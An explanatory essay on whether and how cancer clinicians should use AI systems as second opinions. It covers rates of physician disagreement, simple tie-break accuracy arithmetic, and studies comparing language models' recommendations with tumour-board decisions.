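# AI as a second opinion in cancer care: how clinicians decide when to use a machine's recommendation

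## Second opinions in cancer care and the machines that now offer them

A second opinion is another, equally careful judgement on a patient's case from someone other than the physician in charge, who makes the final decision with the patient and is responsible for it. Cancer patients and their doctors have long relied on second opinions because a mistaken diagnosis can lead to unnecessary surgery or delayed treatment. Software can now offer something similar by reading mammograms and tissue slides, proposing treatments, and answering oncologists' written questions. One view is that these programs should add an opinion when physicians disagree, and that a clinician should decide whether to use it. How useful this could be depends first on how often physicians disagree, and about what.

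### How physicians reach a diagnosis and a plan

Diagnosis usually begins with a symptom or a screening test. A scan shows where the suspicious tissue is, a physician takes a sample of it (a biopsy), and a pathologist, a doctor who identifies disease from tissue, examines thin slices of the sample to decide whether they contain cancer and of what type. Further scans help to stage the tumour by showing how large it is and how far it has spread. Laboratories also test tumours for genetic and molecular features that distinguish subtypes. The choice of treatment draws on much more than these results. *An overview and a roadmap for artificial intelligence in hematology and oncology* (Rösler, Altenbuchinger and colleagues, 2023) lists the physical examination, older medical records and the patient's preferences, and notes that recommendations from clinical trials often need adapting to the individual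 patient.

In many hospitals the case then goes to a tumour board, also called a multidisciplinary team or cancer conference, where oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and sometimes geneticists meet to recommend treatment for individual cancer patients. According to Duwe, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations*, almost all cancer patients receive a recommendation from such a meeting at the start of treatment and again during it. That may be truer of the German and Austrian hospitals where they work than of small hospitals elsewhere, some of which cannot afford a full board. The members work from published guidelines and have to review a lot of information in a short time. The physician in charge still has to take their recommendation to the patient.

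A board can also check another hospital's work. *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients* (Garcia, Spruill and colleagues, 2018) compared the radiology, pathology and genetic reports that patients brought to the Medical University of South Carolina with the reports that followed its board's review.

### Three routes to a second opinion

Reading a scan or a slide takes judgement. Missing a cancer delays treatment, and a false alarm causes distress and further tests. Davidson writes in *Take two*, an editorial on breast biopsies, that pathologists ordinarily show difficult cases to colleagues, and look outside the department if the colleagues cannot agree. Breast specimens often get a second review because they are numerous and hard to interpret.

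Kempt and Nagel, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, distinguish three ways a second opinion comes about: the patient asks for one, the physician asks a peer, or the disease is so hard to diagnose, or a mistake would do so much harm, that one person should not decide alone.

*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) collected surveys in which between 6.5% and 42% of cancer patients had sought a second opinion, most of them for reassurance about the diagnosis or the treatment plan. Younger, better-educated and insured patients were generally more likely to seek one, which suggests that access and confidence matter as well as medical need. Forming a second opinion is also slow, taking a median of 225 minutes at the German cancer centre studied in *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* (Schulmeyer,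 Beckmann and colleagues, 2023).

Physicians usually ask for a second opinion because they are unsure about a particular case, and these cases seem to differ from the ones patients bring. Jahanzeb cites a study of 684 men with prostate cancer in which the second opinion changed the diagnosis in 41.4% of the cases that urologists sent and 25.0% of those that patients sent.

The remaining route to a second opinion is a rule that requires one for every case of a certain type. Many hospitals require their own pathologists to review slides from an outside laboratory before surgery. Breast screening programmes in much of Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Clinical impact of routine second‑opinion reading of [¹⁸F]FDG‑PET/CT* evaluates a routine second reading of whole-body scans in newly diagnosed invasive bladder cancer.

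### How often physicians disagree

The best-known measurement of diagnostic agreement among pathologists comes from a US study of breast biopsies. Working alone, 115 pathologists each read slides from 60 of 240 biopsies, and researchers compared their readings with diagnoses agreed on by a panel of three experienced breast pathologists. Overall agreement was 75.3%. The evidence review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label* also highlights this figure.

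Agreement varied widely by diagnosis. The pathologists matched the panel in 96% of readings for invasive cancer but in only 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer but raise the risk of it). In about 17% of the atypia readings, they diagnosed ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts), a diagnosis that can lead to surgery and radiation.

The study shows that disagreement clusters in the borderline categories. The quarter of diagnoses that differed from the panel's should not be read as the error rate of everyday pathology, because the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases, and each pathologist saw a single slide without being able to order more tests or ask a colleague. The panel's own diagnoses are not certain to be correct either, since its three members agreed unanimously on only 75% of the cases before discussion.

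In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) used existing readings to test by simulation whether a second reader would have helped. According to Cutler and Kolter's summary, misclassification fell from 24.7% to 18% when every case received a second opinion, a reduction of roughly a quarter. Accuracy improved whether or not the first pathologist had felt confident.

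*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* describes a similar simulation for skin biopsies, in which a third independent reading decided between two that differed. The final diagnosis was the one that two of the three readings shared or, if all three differed, the middle one on the scale of severity.

Treatment is harder to measure, and the estimates scatter. Jahanzeb cites a systematic review by Ruetters and colleagues from 2016 in which second opinions changed the diagnosis, the treatment recommendation or the prognosis in anything from 12% to 69% of cases. A range that wide is close to useless as an estimate. It arises partly because some studies count every difference and others only serious ones, and partly because tumours and referral habits vary. Jahanzeb's own review is more recent but not systematic. The individual studies in it are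 more informative than the range:

| Patients seeking a second opinion | Cases | What differed from the first opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer and blood disease patients in a US second-opinion programme | 588 | Diagnosis 5.1%, treatment 27.0% |
| Breast cancer, Netherlands | 591 | Major discrepancy 29.1%, mainly over treatment |
| Breast cancer, US | 1,970 | Discrepancy that affected care 11.47% |
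| Lung cancer, Netherlands | 188 | Diagnosis 9%, stage 13%, treatment 37% |

In studies that separate changes in treatment from changes in diagnosis, treatment changes far more often. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues, 2023) reports on 120 patients who sought a second opinion at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large New York cancer centre. Specialists there reviewed the patients' records and expected 42 of them to do better because their treatment had changed. In 13 of these cases, the treatment changed because the diagnosis had changed. In the other 29, the centre confirmed the first physician's diagnosis but recommended a different treatment.

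Many of the 42 patients had less treatment. Of the 42, 21 had smaller operations or none, and 9 went from treatment to observation, while surgeons added or enlarged an operation for 6. Two of the 120 patients ended up worse off, including one who bled from the tumour while waiting for the second opinion.

These numbers are encouraging, but they have large limitations. The reviewers worked at the institution that had given the second opinions, and they judged expected outcomes rather than actual ones. They defined their terms carefully to limit the bias, but they could hardly remove it. A changed plan shows that two physicians disagreed, but doesn't show that the second was right. In a literature review, *Second Opinion in Medical Oncology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, del Giglio, Serrano and Pereira da Costa (2024) found no studies showing that second opinions improve outcomes for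 medical oncology patients.

The rates could also be too high or too low. People who seek a second opinion tend to have complicated or advanced disease, which would increase disagreement. But the second physician usually knows what the first one recommended, and del Giglio and colleagues suspect that this makes the two more likely to agree. Jahanzeb cites interviews in which Dutch cancer specialists admitted to keeping quiet about minor differences to avoid damaging relations with the referring physician.

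### Four kinds of system

The software discussed here is decision support, which gives a clinician a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. The systems differ greatly in their inputs and outputs.

**Image readers** analyse a digital image, such as a mammogram, a CT scan, a scanned tissue slide or a photograph of a mole, and return a mark on a suspicious area, a score for the likelihood of cancer, or a diagnostic category. Developers train them on large sets of labelled images, adjusting the program's internal parameters until its outputs fit the labels. Physicians often supply the labels, so the disagreements described above can enter the training data. Rösler and colleagues note that most of the medical AI approved by regulators works on images. Some of these programs estimate things that physicians cannot judge by eye, such as whether a tumour carries a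 certain genetic alteration. Because no physician has made that judgment first, the result is closer to a new laboratory test than to a second opinion.

**Treatment recommenders** take a description of the patient (tumour type, stage, test results, earlier treatment) and return one or more treatments. Some apply rules that experts derived from guidelines. OncoDoc, an early system for breast cancer, followed a decision tree and showed the physician the path it had taken. Others also use past cases and the physicians' decisions in them. The most prominent of these was IBM's Watson for Oncology. It was meant to extract the facts from any medical record and recommend treatment based on current evidence, but Duwe and colleagues report that it read medical texts less well than physicians did and could not explain its output. IBM had developed it mainly from US guidelines and patient data from one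 hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, so a hospital abroad that used Watson was in effect consulting a single New York centre. IBM ended the programme in January 2022.

**Radiotherapy planning models** take in a CT scan with the tumour and nearby healthy organs already outlined, along with the dose the physician wants to deliver. Some return a predicted map of how the dose would spread through the body, while others return a complete plan, including the treatment machine's settings. A dose high enough to control the tumour may injure the tissue beside it, and radiation oncologists can differ about how to balance tumour control against that risk.

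**Large language models**, the technology behind ChatGPT, take in text such as a question, a pathology report or a summary of the whole case. They return text, which may be a diagnosis, a ranked list of treatments or a discussion of the evidence. They accept almost any question, and the answer depends heavily on what the clinician types. In 2024 Duwe and colleagues described the treatment options that such models generate as being of questionable quality. Newer models have since replaced the ones they considered, so that judgment needs to be retested before anyone relies on it.

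### What the clinician still has to decide

Whichever of these systems is available, the clinician still decides whether to consult it, how much weight to give its answer, and what to do when that answer contradicts their own judgement.

Doubt is a useful but incomplete guide to when a clinician should ask for a second opinion. In the breast biopsy study, pathologists matched the panel in 63% of the readings for which they wanted a second opinion and in 82% of the others, so their doubts did reflect real difficulty. But they wanted no second opinion in nearly two thirds of all readings, and close to half of all the mismatches occurred there. A clinician who consults the machine only when uncertain will never use it on those cases. A hospital can remove this decision from the clinician by running the software on every case, but that produces many more answers to check.

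How much weight to give the machine's answer depends on when the clinician sees it. Duwe and colleagues outline a process in which the specialists first evaluate the patient and form a recommendation, then look at the machine's and settle on a final one. This leaves an unassisted decision to compare with the assisted one. If the machine's answer is on the screen from the start, no one can tell afterwards what the clinician would have thought without it.

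When a physician decides what to do about a machine that contradicts them, "disagreement" can mean two different things. A case is disputed if physicians with the same information reach different conclusions. But a machine can also contradict one physician on a case where the physician's colleagues would all agree with each other. They might all side with the physician, perhaps because the software misread a poor scan, or they might all side with the machine. A physician working alone can't tell which of these is true, or whether the case would divide the whole department.

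If two pathologists disagree about whether a biopsy shows cancer, a program that answers yes or no has to agree with one of them, and its answer will seem to settle the disagreement whether or not the program is accurate in such cases. Treatment decisions involve more than two options, so the program may agree with neither doctor and leave the tumor board with three proposals.

Kempt and Nagel argue that human and machine second opinions also differ in who bears responsibility. A physician who gives a second opinion takes on part of the responsibility for the diagnosis, so the physician in charge is not solely to blame if that opinion is misleading. Most people would not want to assign part of the blame to software. Kempt and Nagel therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician who disagrees with the machine may need the opinion of another human physician.

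## The case for asking the machine when physicians disagree

Kempt and Nagel's rule begins with a machine that contradicts a physician and ends with a call to another human. The opposite arrangement begins with two physicians who disagree, and brings in the machine to help them. The case for it has four premises:

1. When physicians with the same information reach different conclusions, the case is uncertain.
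2. In an uncertain case, a further opinion is informative if it is independent of the first two.
3. Specialists who could give that opinion are scarce, and software is not.
4. The physicians keep the decision, so they can set a bad answer aside.

If all of this holds, physicians who disagree should ask the machine, and the physician in charge should decide whether to use its answer.

Oncologists have published most of these premises, but separately. Markman (2026), in *The Growing Role of AI in Cancer Care*, compares AI to a "curbside opinion", a quick word with a colleague about a case, after which the physician still decides. A review of AI in tumour boards, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), makes the point about scarcity, noting that cancer is becoming more common, money is tight and the boards' workload is growing. Duwe and colleagues expect AI to reduce variation between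 individual physicians, and want physicians and patients to make the final decision together. ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026) reports that a medical oncologist, a radiation oncologist and a surgeon all said at a lung cancer conference that responsibility stays with the clinician.

None of these sources combines the premises into an argument about disagreement. Markman would have a physician ask the machine about any complicated patient, and Duwe and colleagues describe the machine's recommendation as a regular step in treatment planning. The full argument is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to any of them.

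### How well the premises hold up

Disagreement seems to depend partly on the case itself. In the breast biopsy study it clustered in the borderline diagnoses, and there is similar evidence from chest X-rays. *CheXthought* (2026) had between 2 and 36 people read each image independently, then trained a model to predict from the image alone how often readers would disagree. The predictions came close to the observed rates on 300 test images. The model could not have done this if disagreement depended only on who was reading.

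It is less clear what kind of uncertainty disagreement between physicians reflects. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed a dataset in which physicians judged whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. When the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as for questions without these problems. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds hardly changed. Grading chatbot answers is very different from treating cancer, and these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, the result suggests checking what is missing from the patient's file before consulting a machine, since a machine given the same file will lack the same information.

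There is reasonable evidence that a machine's opinion can help a clinician who has already thought about a case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial in general diagnosis, clinicians who received an AI second opinion scored 14.9% higher on decisions about what to do next than clinicians with conventional resources alone. With the AI's opinion, the score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. But the trial was not about cancer, and physicians had not disagreed about these cases.

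The machine may also have an advantage in independence, because unlike the Dutch specialists in Jahanzeb's review, it has no referring colleague to offend.

The shortage of physicians is the weakest reason for consulting the machine only when physicians disagree. Two physicians must judge the case before they can disagree about it, so the machine saves only a third physician's time. A small hospital with one oncologist has the worst shortage, but it will never have a disagreement to trigger the consultation. To relieve the shortage, it makes more sense to bring the machine in earlier.

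Physicians still make the treatment decision in lung cancer, where regulators had approved no AI tool to determine treatment as of October 2026. But this protects the patient only if the physician recognises a bad recommendation in time. The lung cancer speakers pointed out that nobody can take back a dose of radiation. One of them, Mihaela Aldea, suggested checking whether the patient resembles the people whose data the developers used to build the test.

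### Chen and Gale's oncologist in charge

Another argument for AI in cancer treatment is that physicians have to weigh so many facts at once. In *Physician-Complementing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* (2025), Chen and Gale distinguish AI that replaces physicians, or part of what they do, from AI that makes skilled physicians better at their work. They favour the second kind and fear that the first would replace highly skilled people with less skilled ones.

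Their best evidence that skilled physicians need help is an older study of breast cancer treatment. The physicians said they needed to know about 15 things about a patient before recommending a therapy, but when the researchers analysed the answers, they found that the physicians had used three or four at most.

Chen and Gale do not discuss disagreement between physicians, but this finding suggests one way it could arise. If one oncologist relies on age and kidney function while another relies on tumour genetics and earlier treatment, they can read the same file and recommend different drugs. A machine that listed all 15 facts might then be more useful to them than one that only recommended a drug. But the finding doesn't show that the neglected facts would have changed any recommendation, and some of them may not matter much.

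*Using Artificial Intelligence to Prescribe Cancer Drugs and Perform Other Tasks* (Chen and Gale, 2026) describes how oncologists and software might divide the work. An "AI Doc" proposes a prescription, the oncologist in charge accepts, modifies or rejects it, and the software enters the order once the oncologist has confirmed the decision. Chen and Gale would have oncologists ask which tasks to delegate, which ones the software does better, and how it should report to them. Oncologists should probably still tell patients about treatment decisions themselves. Checking that a long treatment protocol is being followed is a good task to delegate, because software can do it more thoroughly than most people, even without understanding the protocol as a human would.

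Like the four-premise argument, this arrangement leaves the decision with the physician, but it differs in almost every other respect. It involves only one physician, and the machine makes its proposal first, whether or not anyone is in doubt. The oncologist reviews a finished proposal and may never form an unassisted opinion. That seems tolerable for routine prescribing under a fixed protocol, which largely specifies the right answer. It is a poor model for disputed cases, where another opinion is useful only if it is independent. Chen and Gale themselves say the main worry about delegating to software is how to monitor it and correct its mistakes.

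### Clinicians who ask only when they are still unsure

Some clinicians who look for melanoma already do something close to asking the machine when physicians disagree. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians, mostly in Australia and New Zealand: 17 dermatologists, 6 general practitioners with an interest in skin cancer, and 7 melanographers (technicians who image and screen patients' skin). Twenty-five had used AI tools.

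In a few cases, experienced clinicians examined a lesion, could not decide, and consulted the AI as they would a colleague. Much more often, they looked at its answer after they had decided. One melanographer called the AI "a reassuring little friend in clinic". Used this way, the software mostly confirms clinicians' decisions, and several said how much they liked that.

The clinicians who wanted a second opinion saw the AI in different ways. A general practitioner thought of it as "swarm intelligence", because it had learned from so many images. Others thought of it as a peer, and one dermatologist as "a less expert colleague, perhaps". A clinician would normally need a much stronger reason to go against an expert than a junior colleague, so these comparisons imply giving the AI's recommendation very different amounts of weight.

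One dermatologist would remove a worrying lesion even if the AI classified it as benign. Consulting the AI can't change the decision while the dermatologist is still worried, because either result would lead to the same operation. Others hoped a second opinion would spare patients unnecessary biopsies, but that requires clinicians to trust the AI when it classifies a lesion as benign.

Partridge and colleagues also describe a conundrum in which beginners have the most to gain from the software but are the least able to notice its mistakes, while experts can notice them but often feel no need to consult it.

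These clinicians consult the AI when they doubt their own judgment rather than when colleagues disagree, so a physician working alone can do the same. But physicians can be wrong without doubting themselves, as the breast biopsy study showed, and a second reader could expose some of those errors. The interviews also can't show whether consulting the AI led to better decisions. The researchers recruited partly through their professional contacts, and at the time no AI tool was approved for diagnosing melanoma from the magnified skin images that dermatologists use.

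### What a tie-break is worth

Suppose two physicians independently answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lesion is malignant, and each is right 80% of the time. They are both right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). In the other 32% they disagree, so exactly one of them is right.

If the machine decides the cases on which the physicians disagree and is right in a fraction *q* of them, overall accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32*q*.

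| Machine right in disputed cases (*q*) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 80.0% |
| 40% | 76.8% |

One physician alone would have been right 80% of the time, and so would two physicians who settled their disagreements by tossing a coin. The machine therefore improves decisions only if it is right in more than half of the disputed cases, and this holds for any two equally accurate physicians. If it is right in only 40% of those cases, the hospital's decisions will be worse than those either physician would have made alone.

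The 32% figure is plausible. The readers in *CheXthought* disagreed 31.8% of the time, though over several kinds of finding on chest X-rays rather than a single question about cancer. The three AI models tested in the study disagreed with one another slightly more often, at 33.8%, so the answer to a dispute may depend on which model the hospital bought.

The machine can also be consulted before the second physician. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order, so that one human and the machine judge the case independently and a second human decides if they differ. On a yes-or-no question, the final answer in both arrangements is the majority judgement of the three, so the same three judgements always give the same result. If the physicians and the machine are each right 80% of the time, calling the machine last takes two physicians for every case, while calling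 it first takes an average of 1.32. Given the shortage of specialists, the reversed order is preferable, and it also keeps a human in charge of the final choice.

Berger and colleagues tested the reversed order on 10 existing datasets, two of them about skin cancer, by combining judgements that people had already made. It was more accurate than showing the machine's advice to a single person in all 10, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. This gives some support to combining independent opinions, but the study didn't test the procedure in a clinic, and some of the other datasets were about beer reviews and faked videos. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compares the same procedure with a majority vote of three humans and finds that the better option depends on how accurate the humans and the machine are.

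### Why average accuracy misleads

When a machine is 80% accurate, that figure is an average over all cases, and the cases physicians disagree about are not a random sample. It would therefore be a mistake for the machine's vendor to read off the top row of the table.

Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and each physician gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Average accuracy is still 80%. The physicians disagree in 9.5% of the easy cases (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) and 45.5% of the hard ones (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). Since there are equally many easy and hard cases, about 83% of the disagreements (45.5 / 55) are over hard cases.

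If the cases that are hard for physicians are also hard for the machine, the machine is right in 95% of the easy disputes and 65% of the hard ones, or about 70% of all disputes. Overall accuracy is then about 86%, compared with 89.6% in the simpler example. The gain over a single physician falls from 9.6 points to less than 6, although the machine's average accuracy is unchanged.

The opposite can also happen. The next table uses the same physicians and compares three machines, each with an average accuracy of 80%.

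| Machine's accuracy on easy cases | On hard cases | On disputed cases | Overall accuracy with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| 65% | 95% | 90% | 91% |

The machine in the bottom row is the best tie-breaker of the three, even though it would look terrible in a demonstration because it gets a third of the easy cases wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know the machine's accuracy on cases that divided physicians, preferably physicians like its own. Who the physicians are can matter a lot. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the AI was right in about 67% of its disagreements with junior residents but only about 55% of those with consultants.

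In all these calculations, the machine's answer settles every dispute, which conflicts with the premise that physicians keep the decision. Suppose the physician in charge follows the machine in only half of the disputes, chosen with no indication of whether the machine is right, and otherwise keeps their own view. In a dispute between equally accurate physicians, that view is right half the time. With the machine from the top row, overall accuracy drops from about 86% to about 83%, which halves the gain. A physician who could tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones would do better. The argument implicitly assumes that physicians can do this, but its premises give no reason to think so.

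### Errors that physicians and machine share

Physicians and machines can make the same mistakes because a case is hard or because of how the machine was trained. If the physicians who labelled a program's training images tended to mistake a certain kind of benign lesion for cancer, the program will probably make the same mistake. It can therefore share a bias with the two physicians who disagree, even though it had no input from them.

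The data that Berger and colleagues analysed suggest that humans tended to err on the same cases as the machine. When the first human and the machine disagreed, the second human agreed with the machine 71% of the time if it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time if it was wrong. If human errors were unrelated to the machine's, the second human should have been right about equally often in both situations. The procedure still came out ahead because the machine was right in 77% of all cases, but it might not have with a less accurate machine.

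Physicians also share errors with each other, partly because they talk. In the simple example, two physicians disagree in 32% of cases. If the second physician knows what the first one thinks, she might give way in half of those cases, and the first physician might be right in half of the cases where she does. They would then agree correctly in 72% of all cases, disagree in 16%, and share an error in 12%, up from 4%. A tie-break can't correct shared errors. With a machine that is right in 80% of disputes, overall accuracy would fall from 89.6% to 84.8%.

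### Mistakes that nobody disputes

If physicians consult the machine only when they disagree, it can't correct the errors they agree on. Those cases look settled to them, so they have no reason to ask. In the original example, the physicians agree on a wrong answer in 4% of cases, so even a perfect tie-breaker would leave accuracy at 96%. When half the cases are easy and half are hard, that figure rises from 4% to about 6%.

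A machine can flag cancers that two physicians both miss. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes a test on British breast screening images. The tool flagged some women for recall based on earlier mammograms that neither human reader had acted on, and those women later turned out to have cancer. It also missed some cancers that the human readers had caught. A hospital that used the tool only to settle disagreements would have lost its help with the cancers that both readers missed.

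The obvious remedy is to run the machine on every case, but that creates extra work. In the simple example, two physicians would agree and an independent machine with 80% accuracy would contradict them in 16% of all cases. The machine would be right in 3.2% of all cases and the physicians in 12.8%, so four out of five of these alarms would be false, and someone would have to look into each one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with the extra work and tests, and for screening it may well be.

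Berger and colleagues' order does only slightly better here. If the first physician is wrong and the machine is right, the disagreement is at least noticed, but a second physician who makes the same error will side with the first.

### Disputes that have no correct answer

The case for asking the machine when physicians disagree depends on the question having a right answer. Many questions about diagnosis have one, even if it emerges only years later, but disputes about treatment often do not.

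*A Step Toward a Global Consensus on Gastric Cancer Resectability* gives two examples of surgeons disagreeing about stomach cancer surgery. Surgeons and an AI answered the same multiple-choice questions. One question was whether the criteria for operating should stay the same after drug treatment. Of the surgeons, 31% said yes regardless, and 36% said yes, but with cautious use of a pathologist's advice during the operation. The AI chose a more conservative approach for patients whose tumours had responded to the drugs. Another question was when the surgeon should report whether an operation is meant to cure the patient or only to relieve symptoms. The surgeons' most common answers were at the start (45%) and after the final pathology report (25%). The AI chose during the operation, usually right after the tumour is removed.

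In both cases, the AI added another option, with reasons that sounded sensible, instead of breaking the tie. Its reason for the conservative approach was that surgeons should weigh the operation's benefits against its risks, which hardly any surgeon would dispute. But surgeons can reasonably disagree about how much risk a given benefit is worth, and more accurate software would not settle that disagreement.

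The same applies to disagreements that depend on what a patient wants. Chen and Gale mention people who would choose a treatment that keeps them out of hospital over one that offers longer survival. If two oncologists disagree about which of these treatments to recommend, *q* has no meaning, and they should ask the patient.

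## How AI systems perform on cases that divide cancer specialists

A machine is useful for breaking ties only if it is right in more than half of the cases on which physicians disagree. Few studies measure accuracy on those cases. Most research on AI and tumour boards measures concordance, the share of all cases, disputed or not, in which the machine's recommendation matches the board's.

### Language models against tumour boards

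In most of these studies, researchers give a language model an anonymized summary of a real case and compare its answer with the tumor board's decision. *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, a systematic review, found concordance rates from 16% to 100% and a high level of bias in a third of the studies.

Some of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count. In *ChatGPT's Gastrointestinal Tumor Board Tango*, an early test of ChatGPT 3.5 on 115 digestive cancers, 83% of the recommendations fitted the tumor board's overall strategy. That figure leaves out the 19% of cases in which ChatGPT gave only general information about the disease. Counting those cases as failures lowers the rate to about 67%.

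The study with the widest range of cancers took place at a hospital in Hyderabad, India. *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* (2026), in the European Society for Medical Oncology's ESMO Daily Reporter, describes it as a prospective blinded study in which ChatGPT, using GPT-4 or GPT-5, and the hospital's tumour board assessed the same 106 cases across 21 tumour sites. ChatGPT's main recommendation matched the board's fully in 58 cases, partly in 35 and not at all in 13. They agreed most often on the aim of treatment and less often on the choice of drugs. In the 35 partial matches, judges preferred ChatGPT's version 21 times and the board's 14 times, but the article doesn't identify the judges or separate GPT-4's answers from GPT-5's.

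Pergialiotis, Thomakos and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology*, compared "ChatGPT 5.0" with an Athens board on 599 women with cervical, endometrial, ovarian or vulvar cancer. Two reviewers, a gynaecological oncologist and a data scientist, took the board's decision as the correct answer. They counted only differences that would change the overall treatment strategy, so a different drug regimen was still a match. By this generous standard, the model agreed with the board on surgery in 89.5% of cases and on chemotherapy in 91.8%, but on the cancer's stage in only 77.1%. The odds of a treatment mismatch were 2.8 times as high for recurrent cancers as for new ones. The paper dates the model's answers to March 2025, five months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so either the date or the model's name must be wrong.

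Umihanic, Osmanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams in Breast Cancer Treatment*, gave ChatGPT-4.0 short descriptions of 91 women with newly diagnosed breast cancer, whose cases a multidisciplinary board in Tuzla, Bosnia, had discussed in 2023. Four oncologists, two of whom sat on the board, rated how well ChatGPT's plans agreed with the board's, and their average rating was 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 4. Ratings were lower when it was uncertain whether a woman needed surgery or hormone treatment, which is where physicians might want another opinion.

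OpenAI has since superseded all of these models, so the percentages describe older systems.

### What kappa measures

Two parties can agree often without either of them looking at the patient. If a board and a machine each recommend surgery for nine patients in ten, chosen at random, they will match in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

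A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

*Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* (Dogan, Bartin and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o with a board in Van, Turkey, on 100 patients between November 2024 and January 2025. The paper reports "a high concordance rate of 76.4%", but this figure is the kappa of 0.764, which adjusts for chance agreement. The counts imply that the board and ChatGPT made the same choice for 84 patients. The board recommended treatment before surgery for 45% of patients and ChatGPT for 37%, so by chance they would both have chosen it in about 17% of cases (0.45 × 0.37), and immediate surgery in another 14%. Including the rarer options, chance agreement is 32%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.76.

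The Athens results show how much difference the correction makes. The last column is the chance agreement that the other two imply.

| Decision | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 89.5% | 0.64 | 71% |
| Chemotherapy | 91.8% | 0.73 | 70% |
| Targeted therapy | 93.2% | 0.56 | 84% |

Targeted therapy has the highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa, presumably because most of these women did not need a targeted drug and it was easy to agree to leave it out.

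Kappa can also measure how well the judges agree with each other. In the Bosnian study, the four oncologists agreed only modestly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.31. Umihanic and colleagues call this moderate, but on the scale used in *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* (Tini, Novi and colleagues, 2025), moderate agreement starts at 0.41. The figure probably understates the oncologists' agreement a little, since this kappa treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as a complete disagreement, and the four did tend to give the same cases lower ratings. Still, they often differed on how well the same two plans matched, and deciding which plan was better would have been harder.

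### Why a match with the board proves so little

A concordance study compares the machine's recommendations with a tumor board's and treats the board's as correct. Any difference therefore counts as an error by the machine, even if the board was wrong.

Tini and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 101 patients with brain and other nervous system tumours should have radiotherapy. It matched the board in 76% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether GPT-4 was more or less accurate than the board. Suppose the board was right 80% of the time. If GPT-4 gave the right answer every time the board was wrong, it would have been right in 96% of cases. If it repeated all the board's mistakes and added its own, it would have been right in only 56%.

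Whether GPT-4 appears to recommend too much or too little radiotherapy can also depend on the standard used to judge it. In cases with a clear guideline, GPT-4 departed from the guideline 14 times, always by leaving out radiotherapy that the guideline recommended. But in 18 of its 24 disagreements with the board, GPT-4 recommended radiotherapy and the board did not. The board often left out radiotherapy that the guidelines recommended. When a board and a guideline conflict on a yes-or-no question, either answer counts as a mistake by one of the two standards.

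Tini and colleagues had a radiation oncologist from outside the board work from the same summaries, and this specialist matched the board's decision in 90% of cases. GPT-4 agreed with the board less often, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. This suggests that GPT-4 was the weaker adviser on typical cases, but it doesn't show which was right when they disagreed.

Easy cases also raise overall concordance. Suppose physicians agree on 68% of cases, and the machine matches the board in 95% of those but in only half of the rest. Its overall concordance would be about 81%, a high figure that obscures how often it differs from the board on the cases that divide physicians.

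The evidence mostly suggests that AI agrees less with specialists on cases that divide them. *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* (2023) tested an AI that grades prostate biopsies. On slides where at least six pathologists had given the same grade, its agreement with them (kappa) was 0.90 in one set and 0.86 in another, substantially higher than on the full sets. Tini and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. Concordance was lowest, at 70.8%, for cases of intermediate complexity, where practice varies, but highest, at 90.9%, for the most complex cases. There were only 11 of these most complex cases, with one mismatch, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%.

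Concordance studies also tend to leave out disagreements among specialists. The Athens study used the board's recommendations from signed minutes, which recorded a consensus. A recommendation that everyone supported from the start looks the same there as one that half the members initially opposed. So even with 599 patients, the study can't show how the model performed on the cases that divided the board.

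An AI system that always matched the board's recommendations might be valuable to a hospital without a board, but the board itself would gain nothing by consulting it. The system can improve or harm the board's decisions only when the two disagree. In the Hyderabad study, the 13 complete mismatches are therefore probably more informative than the 58 full matches, provided someone finds out what happened to those patients.

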